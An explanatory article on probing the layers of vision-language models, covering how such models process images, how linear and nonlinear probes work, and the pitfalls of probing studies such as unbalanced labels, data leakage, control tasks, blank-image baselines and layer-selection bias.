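# What the layers of vision-language models represent: layer-wise probing, differences between concepts, and the limits of the method

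## What are the layers of a vision-language model, and what does it mean to probe them?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Papers also call such systems multimodal large language models (MLLMs) or large vision-language models (LVLMs). Most consist of three networks in sequence: an image encoder, which turns a picture into vectors; a small connector, which converts those vectors into a form the language model accepts; and the language model itself, which generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The encoder and the language model are both stacks of layers, often a few dozen each, and every layer passes a new set of vectors to the next. Researchers study these intermediate vectors to learn which layers represent a concept, such as the colour of an object or the number of birds in a picture.

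### From pixels to an answer

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how LLaVA 1.5, a popular open model, processes an image and a question, such as a photograph of a red mug on a table and "What colour is the mug?" The software crops the photograph to a square and divides it into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. The image encoder, CLIP, which OpenAI trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors, converts each patch into a vector and passes all the vectors through its layers. In these layers, an operation called attention lets each vector take in information from any other, so the vector for the mug's rim can draw on the handle and the table. The encoder's output vectors therefore describe each patch in its surroundings, and a probe on the vectors that cover the mug may also pick up something about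 the table.

The connector then turns the encoder's vectors into visual tokens, which are vectors of the same length as the ones the language model uses for words. A visual token need not resemble the vector of any actual word, and it sometimes represents more than one patch. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, the connector compresses each two-by-two block of encoder features into a single token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

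Next the model puts the visual tokens and the tokens of the question into one sequence, (v₁, …, v_N, t₁, …, t_M), and processes them all in the same way. A place in this sequence is a token position. The vector that the model holds at position i after layer ℓ is the hidden state h(i, ℓ), with h(i, 0) for the input. Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 language-model layers, so each position passes through 37 hidden states if one counts the input. Each layer computes

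h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + f(i, ℓ),

where a is the output of the layer's attention module and f the output of its feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Unrolled, the hidden state is the input plus everything that all layers so far have added at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Once a layer has added something, it persists unless a later layer actively deletes it, and they saw hints that some components do such deleting.

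Because the hidden state is a running sum, a classifier may be able to read "red" from it after layer 12 even if layer 12 did not compute that information. Layer 3 may have added it, or the visual token may have contained it from the start. A layer profile, the curve of readability across layers, reflects what has accumulated up to each layer, so only its changes between layers give evidence of what a particular layer did.

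The attention module is the only part of the language model that moves information between positions, as Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, point out. At position i, the model computes a query vector q(i) and compares it with a key vector k(j) from every position j. The weight on position j is the softmax, over all j, of

q(i)·k(j)/√d + M(i, j),

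where d is the length of these vectors and M is the causal mask: 0 when j ≤ i, and −∞ when j > i. The softmax exponentiates its inputs, and e to the power −∞ is zero, so no position receives anything from a later one. Language models need this restriction because they learn by predicting the next word, which they must not have access to. In a vision-language model it has a side effect. When the image comes first, the question's tokens can attend to the visual tokens, but the visual tokens cannot attend to the question. At every layer, the hidden states over the mug are exactly the same whether the user asks about its colour, its size or the weather.

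*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the order by comparing the hidden states of image patches with those from the image shown alone, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. With the question before the image, the similarity averaged 0.86 and fell to 0.62 for the most affected patches. With the question after the image, it averaged 0.91, and the difference from 1 was due to the system prompt, which precedes the image in both orders. Although putting the question first gave the patches access to it, Qwen3-VL-8B did worse that way (27.0 against 35.1 per cent on the strictest score of the NaturalBench benchmark), because the position that produces the answer then paid little attention to the distant question. Most model makers recommend putting the image first, so visual tokens normally contain no information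 about the question.

The causal mask is a design choice, however, and the argument above doesn't hold for a model that lets visual tokens attend to the text after them. Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025) loosened the mask in this way in *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference*, and a score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, rose from 32.0 to 38.5.

The answer comes from the last position in the sequence. The model multiplies its final hidden state there by the unembedding matrix, which has one set of weights per word in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the first word of the answer. The hidden state at this position, at any layer, is the answer state. Because it comes last, it can draw on both the image and the question. In LLaVA models, Zhang and colleagues found that image information mostly passes into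 the question's positions first and reaches the last position in the higher layers. The visual tokens and the answer state at layer 10 can therefore hold quite different information, so a finding about "layer 10" is hard to interpret without knowing which position was studied.

### Why "layer 5" differs between models

"Layer 5" can mean layer 5 of the image encoder or layer 5 of the language model, which comes after the whole encoder, so researchers usually say which stack they mean. To compare models with different numbers of layers, they use relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Neither practice helps when the image enters the language model by another route.

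One such route is cross-attention, which the model Flamingo made popular. The image stays outside the text sequence, and extra layers inside the language model let the text positions attend to the encoder's output. *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) stresses that in the plain version of this design, the image vectors receive no lasting updates as the text moves through the layers. Each cross-attention layer only applies its own projections to the same vectors. Visual tokens therefore have no hidden states that change from layer to layer, and so no layer profile, though a researcher can still probe the text positions or the encoder. The added layers also complicate layer numbering. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's models have a cross-attention layer after every fourth ordinary layer, so the layer number depends on whether the added layers are counted, and the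 difference grows by one with each added layer. Inserting visual tokens into the sequence has become the dominant design, according to *CASA*, and most of the work on layers concerns it.

Qwen3-VL inserts its visual tokens in the usual way and then adds more. Following an earlier design, DeepStack, it takes features from three levels of the image encoder, passes each set through a connector of its own, and adds the results to the hidden states of the visual tokens at the first three language-model layers. The update for those layers gains a term:

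h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + f(i, ℓ) + d(i, ℓ), for ℓ = 1, 2, 3.

If a concept becomes easier to read between the input and layer 3, the language model may have computed it, or d may have added it from the encoder. In LLaVA 1.5, only the first explanation is possible.

Among other models built on DeepStack, the original has four such later entries and IBM's Granite Vision has seven. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested which entry the answers depend on. They recoloured one object in a photograph, fed the original version through some entries and the recoloured version through the others, and asked for the object's colour. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, feeding the recoloured version through only the main entry changed 65 to 74 per cent of the answers, and feeding it through only the later entries changed none. In the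 original DeepStack model, the later entries changed 63 per cent of the answers and the main entry changed 5 per cent. The later entries in Qwen3-VL do have some effect, since their influence on the scores of the two colours grew when Du and colleagues washed out the colour in the main entry. Even so, a colour that a probe detects at layer 3 of Qwen3-VL could come from features that hardly affect the answer.

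### What a linear probe does

In 2016 Alain and Bengio, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed a simple way to compare the layers of a network. Freeze the network, record its vectors at one layer for many labelled examples, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the vector. Then do the same at every other layer. They called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers placed at many points at once: the probes have weights of their own but never change the network they measure. For a hidden state h, a linear probe computes

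predicted class = argmax of Wh + b.

W has one row per class, b has one number per class, and the probe predicts the class with the highest score. Each row is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far h extends along it. Training with the usual cross-entropy loss is a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. A concept is linearly decodable at a layer if a linear probe predicts it well on examples it was not trained on.

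A toy example shows what a linear probe misses. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is +1 for a red object and −1 for a blue one, and the second is +1 for a cube and −1 for a ball.

| Object | Hidden state h | Red? | Exactly one of "red" and "cube"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | (1, 1) | yes | no |
| Red ball | (1, −1) | yes | yes |
| Blue cube | (−1, 1) | no | yes |
| Blue ball | (−1, −1) | no | no |

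A probe for colour can use the row (1, 0) for "red" and the row (−1, 0) for "blue", with b set to zero. The red ball then scores 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the probe classifies all four objects correctly.

The last column is the exclusive-or of colour and shape. With two classes, a linear probe answers "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c is positive. The red ball requires w₁ − w₂ + c > 0 and the blue cube requires −w₁ + w₂ + c > 0. Adding the two gives c > 0. The red cube requires w₁ + w₂ + c < 0 and the blue ball requires −w₁ − w₂ + c < 0, which together give c < 0, so no choice of weights classifies all four objects correctly. Some choices get three of the four right, but cross-entropy training on equal numbers of each object does not find them, because its optimum sets all the weights to zero and gives every object a probability of one half. The hidden state still determines the answer, since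 the product x₁x₂ is −1 exactly when the answer is "yes". If a later layer computed that product and stored it as a third number, a linear probe there would succeed.

A probe's accuracy can rise with depth even when no information has been added. Alain and Bengio point out that, by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, a layer that depends only on the previous one cannot contain more information about the input. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but nobody could quickly spot the lion in it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their probes fell almost without interruption from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last block they measured.

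In a vision-language model, the theorem applies to all the hidden states of a layer taken together. It doesn't apply to the hidden state at a single position, because attention keeps bringing in information from other positions. For example, the answer state can contain the mug's colour at layer 20 even if it contained nothing about it at layer 5. In Qwen3-VL, the theorem doesn't apply to the first three layers even when all their hidden states are taken together, because those layers receive new features from the vision encoder.

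Layer-by-layer work on vision-language models followed in 2020, when *Behind the Scene*, by Cao, Gan and colleagues, examined two early transformers, UNITER and LXMERT. Both took in image regions from an object detector. One test sorted the vectors at each layer into two clusters and measured how closely these matched the split between image and text, with 1 for a perfect match. On the Flickr30k photographs, the measure fell from 0.36 to 0.20 through UNITER's 12 layers, so the two kinds of vector became harder to tell apart. In LXMERT, which has separate weights for image and text, it rose from 0.42 to 0.75 before dropping to 0.43 in the last of the five layers that join them. The measure moved in opposite directions through most of these layers in the two models, which is a good reason to be cautious about general statements on what "middle layers" do.

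A related tool, the logit lens, takes a hidden state from an intermediate layer, multiplies it by the model's own unembedding matrix as if it came from the final layer, and lists the words with the highest scores. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) observe in *LATENTLENS* that it works like a linear probe without the training. The logit lens tends to work best in the later layers, where hidden states are closest to the output.

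### Present, decodable, used

A concept is present in a set of hidden states if some function, however complicated, could recover it from them. It is linearly decodable if a linear probe can recover it on new examples better than a suitable baseline. The model uses the concept if altering the information about it in the hidden states would change what the model writes.

Information that a linear probe can decode is present in the layer, but the model may not use it. Suppose the toy model has to name the shape, and its later layers use only the second number. A colour probe still scores 100 per cent, even though replacing the first number with zero changes none of the model's answers. A model can also use information that a linear probe misses. A later layer with a nonlinear feed-forward network could compute the exclusive-or from the two numbers and use it, even though a linear probe for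 it on those same numbers scores at chance, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the model lacks a concept.

In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) rendered scenes of simple solids on a flat ground and trained linear probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B. The probes recovered each object's position on the ground about as well as a reader with exact pixel measurements. But when the same two models had to draw the scene from above, their maps kept only 0.25 and 0.31 of the true ratio of depth to width, which means the drawings lost much of the layout that the probes could decode. The hidden states may hold something closer to positions in the picture, and the probes, which were trained on the true layouts, may have done part of the conversion to ground positions themselves.

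*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model that is shown a red traffic light and answers "green". Either the model never encoded the red, or it encoded it and failed to use it, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. If a probe finds red in the hidden states, that favours the second explanation without proving it, because the probe may be responding to some other cue that goes along with red lights. If the probe doesn't find red, it may have missed it. To find out whether the model uses what the probe reads, a researcher has to intervene by changing the hidden state during a run and checking whether the answer changes.

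## How is a layer-wise probing study run, and what can spoil it?

To draw a layer profile, researchers must choose labelled images, a prompt, a token position, a probe, a way to split the data, a baseline and a rule for comparing layers. Any of these choices can change the shape of the curve even when the model stays the same. A small experiment in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a good example because it involves all of them.

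### The CLEVR experiment

Sheta and colleagues built VLM-Lens, a toolkit that records the intermediate vectors of open vision-language models. The user lists a model, a prompt, a folder of images and the layers to record in a configuration file. The software attaches a small function, called a hook, to each of those layers. The hook copies the layer's output while the model runs, and the software stores the copies in a database. VLM-Lens supports 16 base models and over 30 variants.

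To demonstrate the toolkit, they probed eight models on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-rendered scenes of cubes, balls and cylinders with questions about them. Five groups of questions ask for a colour, a material, a number, a shape or a size, and a sixth group has yes-or-no answers. One colour question, for example, asks for the colour of a small cylinder made of the same material as the big brown object. Each model received the image together with the question. Sheta and colleagues took the vectors at the middle layer and the last layer, averaged them over all input tokens, and trained a probe to predict the correct answer from the average h̄:

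predicted answer = argmax of W₂ max(0, W₁h̄ + b₁) + b₂.

W₁ has 512 rows, so the probe computes 512 intermediate numbers, sets the negative ones to zero and combines the rest. For each group of questions, the researchers used 80 per cent of the examples for training and 20 per cent for testing. They used cross-validation within the training part to choose among 27 combinations of learning rate, batch size and training length. As a control, they trained a second probe on the same vectors with randomly shuffled answers.

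The probes on Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-o were almost perfect for many groups of questions, mostly at the last layer. Colour was the most readable attribute, and its probe was significantly more accurate than its control in all eight models and at both layers. The probes on Qwen2-VL, MiniCPM-o and InternVL also did well on material, number and shape, especially at the last layer. Those on LLaVA-1.5-7B barely beat their controls, although most of the differences were statistically significant, and Sheta and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was less competent. Several features of the study's design make that conclusion and the ranking of the attributes less certain than they look.

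### Images and labels

Raw accuracies for different concepts are not comparable, because some concepts are easier to guess. CLEVR has eight colours but only two sizes, so with balanced classes a guess is right 12.5 per cent of the time for colour and 50 per cent for size. The colour probe can therefore beat guessing by up to 87.5 points and the size probe by only 50. A difference is more likely to be statistically significant when the possible gain is larger, which may partly explain why colour ranked first. One remedy is to divide the gain over chance by the largest possible gain. A colour probe at 80 per cent then scores (80 − 12.5)/87.5 = 0.77, and a size probe at 85 per cent scores (85 − 50)/50 = 0.70, so the order reverses.

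Unbalanced labels cause worse trouble. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, asked models to look at a grid of cards and choose a set that respected limits on cost, weight and other properties. They then trained probes to predict from the answer state whether the model's answer would be right. In the easiest version, with only two cards, LLaVA-OneVision-7B gave 396 right answers out of 400. The probes at layers 1 to 20 reached 98 to 99 per cent accuracy, no better than predicting "right" every time. For this reason many studies instead report the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A useless probe has an AUC of 0.5 whatever the balance of the classes, but the AUC is also unreliable when there are only four negative examples.

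A label can also correlate with something other than the concept being probed. Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved 99.75 per cent of the two-card problems and 5.75 per cent of the eight-card problems. If one dataset combined these problems, a probe that detected only the number of cards would appear to predict whether the model would make a mistake. Dai and colleagues avoided this by training a separate probe for each number of cards.

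Finally, an easy dataset can hide differences between layers. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports this for two text models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. On simple contrasts between matched texts, the probes' AUC was close to 1 at every layer. On harder, mixed data the layers differed, and the best was layer 1 or 2 in five of eight combinations of model and bias type. A flat curve at 99 per cent therefore doesn't show that all layers represent a concept equally well.

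### The prompt

Including a question in the prompt helps in studying how a model works out an answer, but makes it harder to study what the model represents without being asked. With a neutral prompt such as "Describe the image", the answer state may contain little about the mug's colour at any layer, because the first word of a description is usually "The". If the prompt is "What colour is the mug?", the answer state should contain the colour at some layer.

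The CLEVR labels are answers to questions that often take several steps. To name the colour of the small cylinder made of the same material as the big brown object, the model has to locate the brown object, identify its material, find the matching cylinder and look up its colour. A probe can fail on such a question even if the model represents every colour in the scene, because the model may not have worked out which object the question was about. So we can infer little from the weak result for LLaVA-1.5 about whether its visual tokens contain colour.

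A probe can also use the wording of a question to predict the answer. A counting question with many conditions, such as one about brown blocks to the right of a tiny cylinder, probably tends to have a smaller answer than a question about all the blocks. A probe could learn this from the words alone, and in the CLEVR experiment its input included the words. Different wordings may also give different curves. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), which probes vision-language models for how concrete a word is, repeats the analysis with several prompt templates and plots the mean and spread of the results.

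### The token position

A probe on a single patch requires knowing where the object is, which is easier in rendered scenes than in photographs. If the image comes before the question, the patch probe's result does not depend on the question. A probe on the answer state measures what has reached the end of the sequence, so its accuracy may start to rise many layers after the concept becomes readable at the patches. The third option, averaging over tokens, gives one vector per layer without requiring the researcher to choose a token, but it loses information.

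For a linear probe with weights w and T input tokens,

w·h̄ = (1/T) Σ w·h(i),

so scoring the average is the same as averaging the scores of all positions. Suppose a small mug covers 6 of the 576 visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and the question has 36 tokens. The mug then contributes 6 of 612 terms, or about 1 per cent, and variation in the rest of the picture may drown it out.

Averaging the hidden states also discards their order. If each hidden state described only its own patch, a picture of a red mug to the left of a blue bowl would have exactly the same average as the picture with its two halves swapped, and no probe could tell them apart. Real hidden states contain traces of their patch's position and surroundings, so some of the layout survives. Still, a poor result for a spatial relation may be due to the averaging.

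The question's share of the average depends on how many visual tokens the model uses. Its 36 tokens make up 6 per cent of the average when there are 576 visual tokens, but 36 per cent when the connector compresses the image to 64. Vision-language models vary widely in their number of visual tokens, so some of the differences between the eight models may reflect the question's share of the average. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* averages visual tokens and text tokens separately and weights the two averages equally. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a study of diagrams, uses separate probes for the image encoder, the visual tokens and the question.

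Researchers must also choose where within a layer to record the vectors, which is easy to overlook. Sheta and colleagues took theirs from the normalisation step that follows attention. In models built like LLaVA, these vectors are rescaled versions of h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ), recorded before the layer's feed-forward network adds its output f(i, ℓ). Their "last layer" therefore lacks the last update to the hidden state, and their "layer 16" is not quite the same as layer 16 in a study that records the layer's final output.

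### A linear or a nonlinear probe

A probe with a hidden layer can compute combinations that a linear probe can't. In the toy example of red cubes and blue balls, two hidden units are enough to solve the exclusive-or, which no linear probe can solve. A nonlinear probe often produces a higher and flatter layer profile because, at the early layers, it computes some of what the model itself computes later. If the linear curve rises and the nonlinear one is flat, the information was probably there from the start and the model changed its form.

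Researchers disagree about which probe to prefer. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the most accurate probe available, however complex. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information I(T; R) between a concept T and a representation R, which is the number of bits by which R reduces the uncertainty about T. If H(T) is the initial uncertainty and H_q(T | R) is the cross-entropy loss of a probe q on new data, then

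I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

A better probe brings the right-hand side closer to the true value, so there is no reason to weaken the probe deliberately. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation contains the concept or the probe has merely learned the task.

Pimentel and colleagues' argument is sound for mutual information, but mutual information is of little use for a layer profile. Because of the data processing inequality, a perfect estimate for a whole layer could normally only stay level or fall with depth. Most layer-wise studies are meant to find where a concept becomes easy to read, and that requires limiting the probe in some way. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction matters and point out that the field lacks a formal definition of it. "Easy" at least has a clear meaning for a linear probe, but with 512 hidden units it is much harder to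 tell how much of the result is due to the probe itself.

The scale of the vectors also matters. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), which probes a vision-language model for the letter of a multiple-choice answer, warns that without standardised features, probe accuracy reflects the size of the activations more than the information that can be decoded from them. Standardising means subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training data only. Because hidden states are running sums and tend to grow in magnitude with depth, skipping this step could make accuracy rise or fall across layers for reasons unrelated to the concept.

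### Dividing the data

Before dividing the data into training and test sets, researchers have to decide what counts as a new example. CLEVR, for instance, has about ten questions per image. If questions about the same scene appear in both sets, the probe can score higher by recognising the scene. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) avoids the same problem in text by assigning whole words to folds, so that no word appears in both sets. For images, researchers can group the examples by scene.

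A result in *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) shows how far a split can distort a curve. Hong and Quan gave nine vision-language models 1,000 questions twice, once with the real image and once with a black one, and trained probes on the last text position to tell the two conditions apart. In eight models, accuracy was at least 99.6 per cent from the first layer on. In Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, it began at 19 per cent and reached 100 per cent by layer 4. This model receives the image through cross-attention, so the hidden state can't contain anything about the image before the first cross-attention layer. Hong and Quan describe 19 per cent as chance level, but chance for two balanced classes is 50 per cent.

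The pairing of the data probably explains the gap. At the first layers, the two versions of a question have identical hidden states and opposite labels. When one version is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the probe tends to give the test version the training version's label, which is always wrong. Keeping both versions in the same fold would prevent this, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such "pair-aware" folds. Here the mistake lowered the score and is easy to notice. If near-duplicates have the same label, as two questions about one scene may, splitting them between training and test data raises the score, and the mistake is likely to go unnoticed.

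### Control tasks and shuffled labels

A powerful probe may succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a measure of this called selectivity. They studied ELMo, a text model with word vectors at the bottom and two layers above them, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from 45 categories, such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random category. If "cat" drew category 17, every "cat" in the training and test sentences had that label. The label has no connection with grammar, so the probe can only get it right by identifying the word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

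| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored a tenth of a point higher on the real task and over twenty points higher on the meaningless one. It could have reached most of its high accuracy on the real task by memorising words, so that accuracy is weak evidence about grammar. Dropout, the most popular method for restraining probes, didn't help and lowered this probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1.

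Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer was more accurate than the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe on that layer relies on it.

Sheta and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang for their control, but they instead shuffled the answers over the whole dataset, so the same kind of object, or even the same question, can have any label. A probe may memorise these labels for the training examples, but that doesn't help it predict the labels of new ones, so its expected accuracy on the test data is chance, however powerful it is. Hong and Quan ran the same kind of control on three models. They split 1,000 real-image examples into two random halves and trained probes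 to tell the halves apart. Accuracy averaged 48 to 49 per cent and never exceeded 53 per cent at any layer. Descriptions of control tasks often miss the distinction between the two controls. For example, the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describes a control task only as random labels for inputs.

Shuffled labels are still useful because they show the actual chance level when the classes are unbalanced, and a shuffled-label score well above chance would reveal a leak between training and test data. In the CLEVR experiment, a significant lead over the shuffled control shows that the averaged vectors contain information that predicts the answer. That information may have come from the question's wording rather than the image, because shuffling breaks the answer's link to both. The lead also doesn't show how much the 512 hidden units contributed.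 Where the lead is small, as for LLaVA-1.5, the concept may still be present in a form that averaging has hidden.

A proper control task for CLEVR would be easy to build. Eight colours, three shapes, two sizes and two materials make 96 kinds of object. One could assign each kind a random label, fixed across all scenes, and train the probe to predict it. If the hidden states represent the four attributes separately, a linear probe will do badly on these arbitrary labels, whereas a probe with 512 hidden units could probably learn many of them. Comparing a probe's accuracy on this task with its accuracy on the original one would help show how much its results depend on its own capacity to learn labels.

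Control tasks have a weakness too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that success on a random task may not be due to the probe alone. In Hewitt and Liang's results, accuracy also varied with the representation. The same linear probe reached 71.2 per cent on the control task at ELMo's first layer, 65.2 at the second, and 75.7 on a version of the model with untrained layers. Selectivity thus depends partly on how easily the probe can identify the word, or the kind of object in a picture, at each layer.

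### Blank images, missing images and untrained models

To measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the question, researchers can replace every image with a black one, keep the questions and correct answers, and train a new probe. Leaving the image out gives a text-only baseline. Suppose a probe for yes-or-no answers scores 70 per cent with the real images, 62 per cent with black ones and 50 per cent with shuffled labels. The probe beats the shuffled control by 20 points, but it can gain 12 of those without any information from the images. Adding such a baseline would be the most useful improvement to the CLEVR experiment, and it takes only one more run of each model.

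The new probe is necessary because blank images produce unusual hidden states, and a probe trained on real images could fail on them simply because those states differ from its training data. Hong and Quan's probes could tell blank images from real ones at nearly every layer, and could recognise images of random noise just as easily. Hong and Quan also ran their models with an unrelated photograph that contained none of the objects in the question. This is a more natural baseline because the model still receives an ordinary picture.

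A probe can also be run on an untrained model, which has the same architecture but random weights, so nothing the probe reads from it comes from training. This baseline often scores high. In Hewitt and Liang's work, a linear probe on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3 per cent accuracy, only 0.3 points less than on ELMo's trained second layer. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probes models of brain recordings, reports a case where an intermediate layer scored 0.202 higher than the output, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The untrained model's curve across layers had the same shape, so the peak came from the architecture.

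For a vision-language model, the most informative random-weight control would keep the trained image encoder and connector and randomise only the language model. A probe might well read colour from such a model, because the running sum still includes the original visual tokens. Only the difference between the trained and randomised curves would then be evidence about what the language model's training contributes.

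### Description length

Accuracy measures how well a probe does at the end of its training and ignores how hard the task was to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that includes both. Imagine that Alice has hidden states and labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block of t₁ labels without any compression, which costs log₂K bits each for K classes. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end. The total is

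L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ pₖ(labels of block k+1),

where pₖ is the probability that the probe trained on the first k blocks gives to the correct labels. A probe that learns from few examples starts to save bits early.

Suppose there are 1,000 objects, each red or blue, and the first block of 100 takes one bit per object. At layer A, the probe gives the right colour a probability of 0.9 for every object after that block. At layer B, it gives 0.6 until it has seen 500 objects and 0.9 afterwards. Layer A needs 100 + 900 × 0.152 = 237 bits, and layer B needs 100 + 400 × 0.737 + 500 × 0.152 = 471 bits. The two layers would look equally good if the probes were tested only at the end of training.

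Voita and Titov measured description length on Hewitt and Liang's task, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random labels than for the real ones (96.3 against 93.7 per cent), but the random labels took 302 kilobits to encode and the real ones 173. Description length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. Whether the first or second layer had the higher accuracy depended on the seed, with margins of 0.1 to 0.2 points, while the code lengths stayed at about 96 kilobits for the first layer and 115 for the second.

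So the first layer scores better on description length, and the second scores better on selectivity. Any regularity that helps to predict the label, including word identity, shortens the description length, whereas selectivity subtracts what a probe can achieve through word identity. Anyone who claims that a concept is "best represented" at some layer therefore needs to say which measure they used.

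A variational version adds the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the number needed to correct its errors. Voita and Titov got similar results from both versions. The online version is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe trained several times. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that it also usually gives the tighter estimate. Neither version shows whether the regularity comes from the image or the question, so the blank-image baseline is still necessary.

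### The cost of picking the best layer

The CLEVR experiment fixed its two layers in advance, which avoids the bias of picking the best-scoring layer afterwards, but two layers are too few to show how accuracy changes through the model. If a probe scores 70 per cent at layer 16 and 80 per cent at layer 32, accuracy may have risen steadily in between, or it may have peaked at 95 per cent at layer 22 and then fallen. Finding out requires probing many layers, which makes it tempting to report the best one.

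Suppose a study tests a probe on 100 examples at each of 32 layers, and none of the layers contains any information about the concept, which has two equally common values. Each probe has an expected accuracy of 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 points. If the layers are independent, the highest of the 32 results lies on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer should score about 60 per cent. Any one layer has about a 3 per cent chance of reaching 60 per cent accuracy by luck, but the chance that at least one of the 32 does is about 60 per cent. With 1,000 test examples, the expected maximum drops to about 53 per cent. Searching over positions as well increases the number of probes to 18,432 for 32 layers with 576 patches each, and the best of those would score about 70 per cent on 100 examples by luck.

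Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their errors are correlated, and picking the best layer inflates the score less than it would if the errors were independent. Published estimates of this inflation vary considerably. *Character Information in Language Models* compared twelve layers per model and found an average inflation of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, choosing the layer on separate validation data lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 at most. In 9 of its 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer that had seemed to beat the output turned out to be worse. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports almost no inflation for two text models, but its comparison mainly concerns the number of dimensions the probe uses.

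The standard remedy is nested cross-validation, which Dai and colleagues used. They divided their data into five parts and held one out. They cross-validated probes for every layer within the other four parts, chose the best layer, and then tested a probe for that layer on the held-out part. They repeated this until each part had been held out once, and ran it all with five random seeds. The held-out examples never influence the choice of layer, so the score is a fair estimate for the whole procedure. Dai and colleagues still plot the full curves, but they call any peak picked from them exploratory.

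Shuffled labels can help here too, provided that the search for the best layer is repeated for each shuffle. This means training probes at all layers and recording the highest score each time. The real peak then has to be high relative to the distribution of these maxima. Dai and colleagues shuffled labels only at the layer they had already chosen, and they don't present the result as a significance test.

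Even a fair score for the best layer doesn't establish which layer is best. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the trend across layers as well as the peak, and repeating the analysis with other seeds and splits. The selected layer can vary widely, as the records of Dai and colleagues show. On visual problems with four cards, where the probes for Qwen2.5-VL-3B reached an AUC of about 0.75, the layers selected in the five rounds of one run were 25, 28, 28, 27 and 28. On problems with six cards, where the AUC was about 0.55, they were 2, 28, 28, 27 and 5 in one run and 1, 32, 2, 20 and 19 in another. A study with a single split could have reported any of these as the layer where the model represents whether it will solve the problem.

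## How can layers be compared without training a probe?

A probe tests for one concept at a time and needs labelled examples of it. Researchers often ask broader questions, such as whether layers 10 and 20 arrange the same images in the same way, and answer them by comparing the hidden states directly. They run n images through the model, record one vector of p numbers per image at each layer, and stack each layer's vectors as the rows of an n-by-p matrix. The usual measures take one or two of these matrices and return a single number. Each measure is unaffected by certain changes to the vectors and may be only slightly affected by others, so it can miss a change in how the model represents a concept.

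### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two hidden states a and b is

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths, and applying the same rotation to both does not change it. The vectors must have the same number of dimensions, and the dimensions must mean the same thing, so it is better suited to comparing two layers of one language model than two different models. Neighbouring layers usually score high because each layer adds only a little to the running sum, though that small addition may still include the answer.

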